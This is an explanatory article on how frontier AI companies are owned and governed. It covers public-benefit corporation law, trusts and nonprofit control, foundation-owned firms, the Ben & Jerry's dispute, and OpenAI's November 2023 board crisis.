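# Who owns and controls frontier AI companies: public-benefit corporations, nonprofit control, trusts and joint ventures

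## What kinds of owners do frontier AI companies have?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. People in the field often call these companies labs. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models inside Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

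Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary business corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual structures. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of Anthropic's. Both companies say these arrangements help them keep a public mission while raising very large sums from investors. Whether the arrangements work depends on who can overrule whom and on what each owner is paid.

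### Shareholders, directors and duties

A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Shareholders elect a board of directors but do not run the company themselves. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The company's founding document, its charter, sets out its purpose, the classes of shares it may issue and what the holders of each class may vote on.

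Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In an ordinary corporation, they serve the company and its shareholders, which in practice means the shareholders' long-term financial interest. Courts give directors considerable discretion, so a board may delay a product or spend heavily on safety if it honestly believes that the company will be worth more in the end. The board has a much weaker legal defense if it admits to giving up shareholders' money purely for the good of other people.

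Shareholders who think directors have broken their duty can sue, and a small holding can be enough. A Tesla shareholder with nine shares won a case that cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package, although an appeal later restored it, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

A share normally carries both control rights and economic rights. Control rights are the power to elect directors or to approve or block decisions. Economic rights are the right to a share of profits, dividends or sale value. In a simple company, someone with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the dividends, but a charter can divide votes and dividends in different proportions.

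A hypothetical bakery has two owners. Ana holds one share, which carries all the votes. Ben paid $1 million for the other shares, which entitle him to all the money the bakery pays its owners. If the bakery earns $200,000, the directors Ana elects decide whether to pay it out or buy a new oven with it. Ben receives whatever they pay out, but he cannot replace them or force them to pay. If a chain offers $5 million for the business, Ana decides whether to sell, and Ben receives all the money if she does.

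Anthropic has done much the same on a larger scale. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, the seven co-founders control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. Another class, held mainly by business partners, has ordinary economic rights and almost no votes. Technology companies have long given founders extra votes, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of the design to earlier companies. The founders of Google and Facebook, however, got their extra votes on shares that also carry economic rights, whereas Anthropic's founders hold their economic stakes separately from their controlling share.

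### Five arrangements

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, the directors serve the shareholders' interest, and the profits belong to the shareholders. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can dominate such a company without changing its legal form.

A public-benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with shareholders. But its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written in its charter. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

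A nonprofit-controlled company is a for-profit company whose directors are chosen by a nonprofit. The nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend any surplus on its stated mission rather than pay it out as dividends. OpenAI has this form, and its business has also been a public-benefit corporation since the restructuring that Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

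When a trust elects a company's directors, the trustees hold a special share that mainly lets them elect and remove some or all of the board. They do not manage the company or receive any of its profits. Anthropic, also a public-benefit corporation, is the only one of the five labs with such a trust.

Organisations can also share a business by contract. In a joint venture, two or more of them own and finance a company or project together and agree on how to divide the decisions and the proceeds. A revenue share is a looser arrangement in which one party pays the other a percentage of sales, whether or not there is a profit. Anthropic pays fees of this kind to sell Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces. According to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), those sales came to about $2.16 billion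 in 2025 and the fees to roughly $351 million, or about 16% of sales. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year, so a partner entitled only to a share of profits would have received nothing.

A company can combine these arrangements freely. PBC status changes what directors must consider, while a controlling nonprofit or a trust changes who picks the directors. A revenue share changes who gets paid first and need not affect the board.

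### The five companies in late 2026

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest economic holders | Listed on a stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft; other investors include SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Nvidia and MGX | No |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | The Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share and the public shareholders elect three | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, the seven co-founders about 10% together | Yes, Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
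| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders have shares with extra votes | Large investment funds and the founders | Through Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has shares with extra votes | Large investment funds and Zuckerberg | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation under Texas law | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each | Musk 46.4%, Valor Management 3.8% | Through SpaceX, Nasdaq, since June 2026 |

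Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports the Amazon and Google percentages from the amended filing Anthropic made days before its listing. Those shares give neither company a general vote. The co-founders' one-tenth stake is a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). That article also calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. This is true only among companies whose main business is AI, since Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX went public earlier.

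The Trust has a four-to-three majority on Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the arrangement as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together.

OpenAI publishes less because it has no public shareholders to inform. Taylor valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. Two months later, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* gave a reported valuation of $500 billion for the whole company, which would put the Foundation's stake at about 26%. OpenAI has raised more money since, so the percentage has probably changed. The table's list of outside investors also dates from December 2025.

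xAI no longer has shareholders of its own. Its merger into SpaceX closed in February 2026, according to SpaceXChart's *S-1 Summary*, an unofficial guide to the SpaceX filing, and anyone who wants a stake in its models now has to buy rockets and satellites along with them. In SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), AI is one of three business lines. It lost about $1.2 billion in 2025 on the company's adjusted measure, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and pay in shares. The satellite internet business earned about $7.2 billion on the same measure. A lab inside a larger group can draw on the earnings of the group's other businesses, as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI work also can. At SpaceX those earnings did not cover all the costs, and the group as a whole made a net loss of about $4.9 billion in 2025.

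SpaceX then raised about $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale barely reduced Musk's control. He owns 46.4% of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*, but his ten-vote shares bring his portion of the votes to about 83.5%. Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board as long as any of those shares exist, and Musk can also choose the remaining directors while he has more than half of all the votes.

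The other shareholders also cannot easily sue. According to Mint, Texas law lets SpaceX bar suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and an arbitration clause rules out class actions. Nobody else has enough votes to remove Musk from SpaceX, although he once told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

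### Why depart from the ordinary form?

The argument for unusual ownership is that when a lab releases an unsafe model, its owners receive the profit, while most of the harm falls on people who own no part of the lab. Limited liability adds to the problem because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, even if the harm exceeds the company's total worth.

Some invented numbers make the size of the problem plain. A lab worth $100 billion can release a model now and earn an extra $2 billion. There is a 1% chance that the release leads to an accident that costs the public $500 billion, which is an expected harm of $5 billion. Suppose that the courts work perfectly and strip the company of everything it has. The owners' expected loss is then 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. They come out $1 billion ahead on average, and so a board that serves only them should approve the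 release, even though the owners and the public together come out $3 billion behind. (Real owners would suffer in a real catastrophe along with everyone else, which narrows the gap without closing it.)

PBC status addresses this by letting the directors take the $5 billion into account. But that permission has little effect if the shareholders can replace any director who uses it, so a further step is to let a nonprofit, or trustees who gain nothing from the release, choose the directors. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. It also said it had passed up commercially attractive products, such as image and video generation, to keep its computing power for research and safety, as The Straits Times reported. That is the company's own account, and a company short of computing power might have made the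 same choice for purely commercial reasons.

A rival view holds that law and competition decide how labs behave and that ownership hardly matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lab can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose years of progress and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The paper also cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic needs revenue to pay bills of that size, whoever elects its board. The company itself seems to accept part of this view. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

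If that is right, the remedy is a law that requires liability with compulsory insurance, requires licences, or lets an outside supervisor stop a release. Such a law would bind Meta and xAI as firmly as it would a PBC. Law is the last of three steps in Rosenbacke and colleagues' paper, after publication and contracts. The paper does not compare forms of ownership, but they first ask of any lab who inside it can stop a release. The answer depends partly on ownership, because whoever elects the directors can replace a board that blocks a release.

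A more direct objection is that shielding a board from shareholders also shields it from people who may be asking for more care. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg's extra votes made those activists easy to ignore. A trust or a nonprofit is supposed to differ from a founder with extra votes because its members have a mission to serve and no shares to protect. But somebody still has to notice if they serve it badly, and shareholders without votes are poorly placed to act.

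Supporters of unusual ownership can reply that the law responds slowly, since directors may know about a dangerous capability months before any regulator does. They can add that competition rarely dictates every decision, such as the exact week of a release. On this view, ownership matters for decisions that neither the law nor competition settles, and the disagreement is about how many of those there are. The five labs allow a rough test, since they sell into the same markets under largely the same laws. If ownership matters much, OpenAI and Anthropic ought to act differently from the other three. Even a clear difference might not be due to ownership, because people who already worried about AI founded both companies and might have run an ordinary corporation in much the same way.

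## What does public-benefit status require, and what has it changed at other companies?

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, the US state where most large listed American companies are incorporated. Delaware created the form in 2013 in response to the harm companies can do to people outside them, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Other states have similar laws and often call such a company a benefit corporation. The status legally protects directors who want to put the public ahead of profit, but very few people can use it to challenge directors who put profit first.

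### What the directors must do

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules for PBCs in eight short sections, 361 to 368. Delaware's ordinary corporate law covers everything else. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect on people, communities or interests, or any reduction in harm to them, except a benefit to shareholders as shareholders.

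No official judges whether a company's stated purpose is demanding. Lemonade, a listed insurer, describes its mission as selling insurance with charitable giving as a core feature. Warby Parker, an eyewear company, promises access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, which is close to a description of its ordinary business. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, and its board decides what "responsible" means.

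Section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the purpose stated in its charter. An ordinary Delaware board may consider employees or neighbours only as far as this ultimately helps shareholders, whereas a PBC's board must consider their interests in their own right. The statute does not rank or weight the three considerations.

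The invented lab can earn $2 billion from a release with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the lab is a PBC, its board can refuse the release because the expected harm is $5 billion, or approve it after weighing that harm against the revenue and the good it expects the model to do. In either case the board has balanced the interests, and the law protects its decision.

Section 365(b) provides that protection. A court will treat directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, free of personal conflict, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. A co-founder with billions of dollars in stock can therefore usually vote on whether to delay a profitable model and still count as disinterested.

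Delaware companies also commonly have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though it cannot cover bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance interests counts as neither, unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who proved that a board had ignored the public benefit might therefore collect nothing from the directors, and would mostly have to seek a court order, such as one stopping a deal.

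At least every two years, the board must send shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The statement has to give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. But the board chooses the objectives and standards. A lab could make publishing safety research its objective, count its papers and report success without mentioning what its newest model can do. The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. CNA notes that some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices.

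### How a company adopts or drops the status

Until 2020, converting an ordinary Delaware corporation into a PBC, or a PBC into an ordinary corporation, required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. The legislature then cut this to a majority, as Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explained. The legislature also abolished a special right that let shareholders who opposed a conversion into a PBC have a court value their shares and be paid that amount in cash.

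The current subchapter has no special voting rule, so the usual rule for charter amendments applies. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Implements Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, the board must approve, and so must holders of a majority of the outstanding votes and a majority of any class of shares entitled to vote separately.

The change made public-benefit status easier both to adopt and to drop. In a company with 100 votes, an investor who wanted to keep the status could once block its removal with 34 votes, but now needs 50. A founder with a majority of the votes can remove it over the objections of every other shareholder, provided the board proposes the amendment and the company hasn't chosen to require a larger majority in its charter.

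### Who can take the board to court?

If criminals used a lab's model to break into a hospital and destroy its records, the hospital might have a claim against the lab under other law, such as negligence or product liability. But it could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Under section 365(b), PBC directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The subchapter also doesn't assign any regulator to enforce the balance.

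Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing shows how much difference the second test makes. The company sold its shares at $83 each. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a post on a website with no official standing, puts the outstanding shares at about 13.2 billion. Two percent of those is 264 million shares, worth about $22 billion. The figure would be $30 billion using the $1.5 trillion valuation in WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, but that valuation includes employee options and shares that Anthropic has not yet issued,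 and the statute counts only outstanding shares.

| Company | Value of outstanding shares | 2% of that value | What plaintiffs must hold between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it were still private | About $1.1 trillion | About $22 billion | About $22 billion |
| Anthropic as a listed company | About $1.1 trillion | About $22 billion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at $83 |
| A small listed PBC | $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

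So the listing cut the required holding by a factor of about 11,000. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the test together. They would need fewer shares if the price rose and more if it fell.

OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its shareholders still need 2% of its shares to sue over its public-benefit duties. That stake would be worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation reported in December 2025. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft hold enough, and perhaps a few of the largest investors do too. Smaller investors would have to find others and combine their holdings to reach 2%.

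Even at a listed company, people who sue on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision, so a campaigner cannot wait for a reckless release, buy $2 million of stock and then sue over it. The law gives shareholders the power to enforce the board's duty to weigh the public's interests, but most of them bought their shares to make money, and they often gain when the board neglects that duty.

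### The first ruling on the balancing duty

For thirteen years, PBC boards had little guidance beyond the text of the statute. Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it had not become a PBC. On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. It is the first decision on the duties of PBC directors, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

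The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC outside the AI industry that lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. In early 2025 it was running out of cash, and its debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), two funds that had already lent to MPower, and that owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered $20 million in new money. In return they wanted the option to turn about $109 million of MPower's debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of what investors had paid in 2021. If the funds converted everything, they would own about 85% of the company.

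A committee of three independent directors looked for a better offer and then approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had demanded a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers had recommended one, but the company never held it. Shareholders with roughly 30% of the stock sued the committee and the funds.

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision about the cosmetics company, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best value reasonably available for its shareholders. Cook held that this requirement cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute obliges them to balance other interests against the price. He then dismissed the whole case under the protection in section 365(b). The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for better terms. Their complaint did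 not address what the committee knew about students, other affected people or the company's purpose.

For a lab, the ruling matters most in a takeover. Anthropic's board could reject the highest bid, or accept a lower one from a company with stronger safeguards, and a shareholder could not win a lawsuit just by pointing to the lost money. The same freedom would also help a board that handed control to a favoured investor on poor terms, which is roughly what MPower's shareholders alleged. MPower's directors won without having to show that the deal was good for students.

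The ruling also leaves fewer ways to challenge a dangerous release in court. Cook read the "sound judgment" requirement as a test for waste, meaning a transaction in which the company gets literally nothing for what it gives. Releasing a model that brings in revenue would easily pass. Plaintiffs would do better to argue that the board was badly informed, since Cook suggested that PBC directors must inform themselves about all the interests they must balance. If later courts agree, a board that approved a model without asking for its safety tests would be more exposed to liability than one that read alarming results and released it anyway. Shareholders can ask for a company's internal records before they sue, and Cook noted twice that MPower's shareholders had not done so.

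Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, before anyone had gathered evidence, and a higher court may disagree. He also left open whether a court could review the reasonableness of a PBC board's balancing more strictly when control of the company changes hands. Still, the directors won against shareholders who wanted more money, and no Delaware court has yet made a PBC do more for its public purpose.

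### How xAI gave up its status

xAI shows how little may happen when a lab leaves the form altogether. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, as Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, first reported. Its stated aim was a positive effect on society and the environment. Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and had to publish a report on its impact.

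xAI ended its public-benefit status in May 2024 through a filing with Nevada's secretary of state, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's own public mission. The public learned of the change about fifteen months later, from an August 2025 CNBC report that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* draws on. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the filings and accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it.

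In the meantime, lawyers and the press kept describing xAI as a benefit corporation, though it no longer was one. Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism*, a lawyer's article from late 2024, asked whether the investors putting $5 billion into xAI had overlooked the risks of its benefit status. Fortune (2025) listed xAI among the public-benefit AI companies in May 2025. That same month, Musk's lawyer called xAI a benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report.

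According to the summary, xAI also never published an impact report. It was a public-benefit corporation for little more than a year, so probably only one report fell due, and one missing report is weak evidence of bad faith. But the company left no record of what it thought the status required, so nobody can compare its conduct under the status with its conduct afterwards.

A private Delaware lab could in principle also drop its public-benefit status without announcing it. Its charter is a public record, but someone has to look it up, and its statements to shareholders can stay confidential. Anthropic can no longer do this because, as a listed company, it would have to tell its shareholders, and therefore the public, before they voted on dropping the status.

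### Have other PBCs behaved differently?

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined venture capital investments in PBCs between 2013 and 2019 and found that ordinary profit-seeking funds were investing in PBCs in significant numbers. There had been an early worry that investors would avoid these companies.

Shareholders of listed companies have not objected much either. In 2021 Veeva, which sells software to drug makers, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. Lemonade and Warby Parker were already PBCs when they went public in 2020 and 2021.

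Investors may expect the status to cost them nothing. Veeva's stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive, which a software company would want to do anyway, and to create good jobs. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purposes of listed PBCs and judged most too vague and aspirational to have legal force or to reliably check what the companies do. They expected shareholders, who still elect the board, to shape how such companies behave. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had met their state's reporting rules. Most were small and new, and the laws were young, so a large lab with a legal department would probably do better.

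These studies cover funding, wording and paperwork. They do not compare PBCs with similar ordinary corporations to see which treat customers or the public better. Such a comparison would be hard because founders who choose the form may already care more about public benefit.

The finding about investors does seem to carry over to AI. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its board might decide against shareholders, yet WFTV reports that the offering of 980 million shares sold above the initial range of $70 to $78. Public-benefit status plainly did not keep investors away, but it may have lowered the price. Demand for AI shares could have hidden a discount, and nobody can observe what shares in an ordinary corporation with the same models would have sold for.

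### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has a much longer record of putting an organization with a set purpose in charge of a business. Danish founders have often left a controlling stake to a foundation, which has a charter and a board but no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of its shares and 77% of its votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has about 30% of the brewer's shares and roughly three-quarters of its votes. Both foundations spend much of their income on science grants, and other investors trade the companies' remaining shares on the stock exchange.

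Economic theory gives some reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do worse, because nobody on a foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, and so nobody has a strong personal reason to watch its managers. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing that prediction. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those owned by foundations performed no worse than the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that these companies also have better reputations, pay more and keep their employees longer.

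Some of this may reflect which companies foundations come to own. A founder with a failing business has little to leave to a foundation, so foundation-owned companies start with an advantage. Denmark also has a government authority that supervises commercial foundations, but no comparable authority supervises a PBC's purpose.

OpenAI is the closest match among the labs. Its Foundation appoints the board and owned about 26% of the business in late 2025, close to Novo's 28%. The Danish research gives some reason to think that foundation ownership can last and need not hurt a company commercially. Financial caution is less likely to carry over, because the leading labs compete by spending enormous sums in advance. Anthropic, for example, has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to WFTV.

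A foundation can also be a forceful owner. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed out the drug maker's chair and six other directors after a disagreement over how much of the board to replace, and the Foundation's own chair took over. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the Foundation used its power to speed up a commercial recovery. The Danish studies do not test whether foundations hold back profitable products that might hurt the public, which is what people hope a lab's controlling body will do.

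### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and the doctoral student Idan Reiter count only three companies in which guardians of a mission, with no stake in the company, could overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gioino (2026) reports their argument in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Its directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold the ice cream in Israel.

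Customers organised boycotts against the decision, and pension funds of several US states sold almost $1 billion of holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors, who had set out to stop the sales, and gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

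Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt their own cause as well as the investors. The damage to investors is hard to measure because the Ben & Jerry's dispute can explain only part of the fall in Unilever's shares. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins, and within the six months its shareholders reacted badly to news that it was trying to buy the drug company GSK's consumer-health business. The arrangement did succeed in some respects. It prevented open conflict for twenty years, and without it Unilever might have dropped the brand's campaigns much sooner.

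Their case about the mission is stronger, because the result was plainly the reverse of what the directors wanted. Fried's remedy is to let investors remove the guardians if enough investors agree. He expects guardians who can lose their posts to push the company in the direction they favor, but to back off before they go too far. But a lab's guardians matter most when they want to stop something that nearly all the investors want, and under Fried's remedy they would probably lose then.

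How Unilever bypassed the directors may be the most useful part of the story for AI companies. The 2000 agreement gave the independent board authority over the social mission but left financial and operational decisions to Unilever, which treated the Israeli business as a financial and operational matter. At an AI lab, directors might similarly call an early release a safety matter while managers called it a commercial one, and the outcome would depend on who had the authority to classify it.

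## Why was OpenAI's nonprofit board unable to remove its chief executive in 2023?

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had to share power with Unilever, OpenAI's nonprofit directors had sole control of the company in November 2023 and could legally dismiss anyone in it. On November 17 they fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later they gave him his job back, and all but one of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. Despite its legal power, the board could not make employees stay without Altman or stop Microsoft from hiring them.

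### The structure from 2015 to 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would rely on donations. In early filings reviewed by Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its goal as advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors.

Donations soon looked too small. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, later testified that the founders realised in 2017 that further progress would take a very big computer, and began discussing for-profit ways to pay for one. Musk insisted on control and most of the economic interest. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

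That year OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from a corporate charter, the legal document that establishes a company. In it OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

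The Charter was a non-binding statement of principles until contracts gave it some legal force. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling and the nonprofit would receive the rest. All investors and employees signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

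Investors in the for-profit business also received a written warning that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). The campaign Not For Private Gain quotes a clause from the company's operating agreement that put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

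These terms were stricter than public-benefit status. Public-benefit status would let the invented lab's directors approve or refuse their $2 billion release, but OpenAI's terms would have required them to refuse it once they judged it bad for humanity. In December 2024, when OpenAI wanted to change its structure, it wrote that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the company.

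In 2019 the board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 it had six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### Five days in November

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy posted on a forum, is the fullest inside account of the firing. It records Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The events of November 2023 had become part of the case. Gioino reported that a jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

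Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It became feasible only when several directors left for unrelated reasons and most of the remaining directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, who asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against each other. He used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman or Brockman, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

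On Friday 17 November, the four directors voted 4–0 to fire Altman. Six months later, TIME reported that only three directors were behind the decision, but trial testimony put the number at four. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him.

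In explaining the firing, the directors have since emphasized Altman's honesty more than the clash journalists first described between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. In a 2024 podcast, Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). McCauley told the court that directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had given him little justification beyond saying he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

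Safety was still part of the dispute. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The outside directors depended on the chief executive for much of what they knew about the company's models, so if he misled them, they could not tell whether a release was safe.

Over the weekend, investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Under OpenAI's documents, the directors owed their duty to humanity and were not required to keep the company alive, so her remark was less reckless than it sounds. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure the board was not facing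 them.

The directors also briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors got nothing. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner disputes this account. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she has said that she did not arrange the call about a merger and that the other directors did not support one.

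On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that firing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing. He told the court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary", made because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

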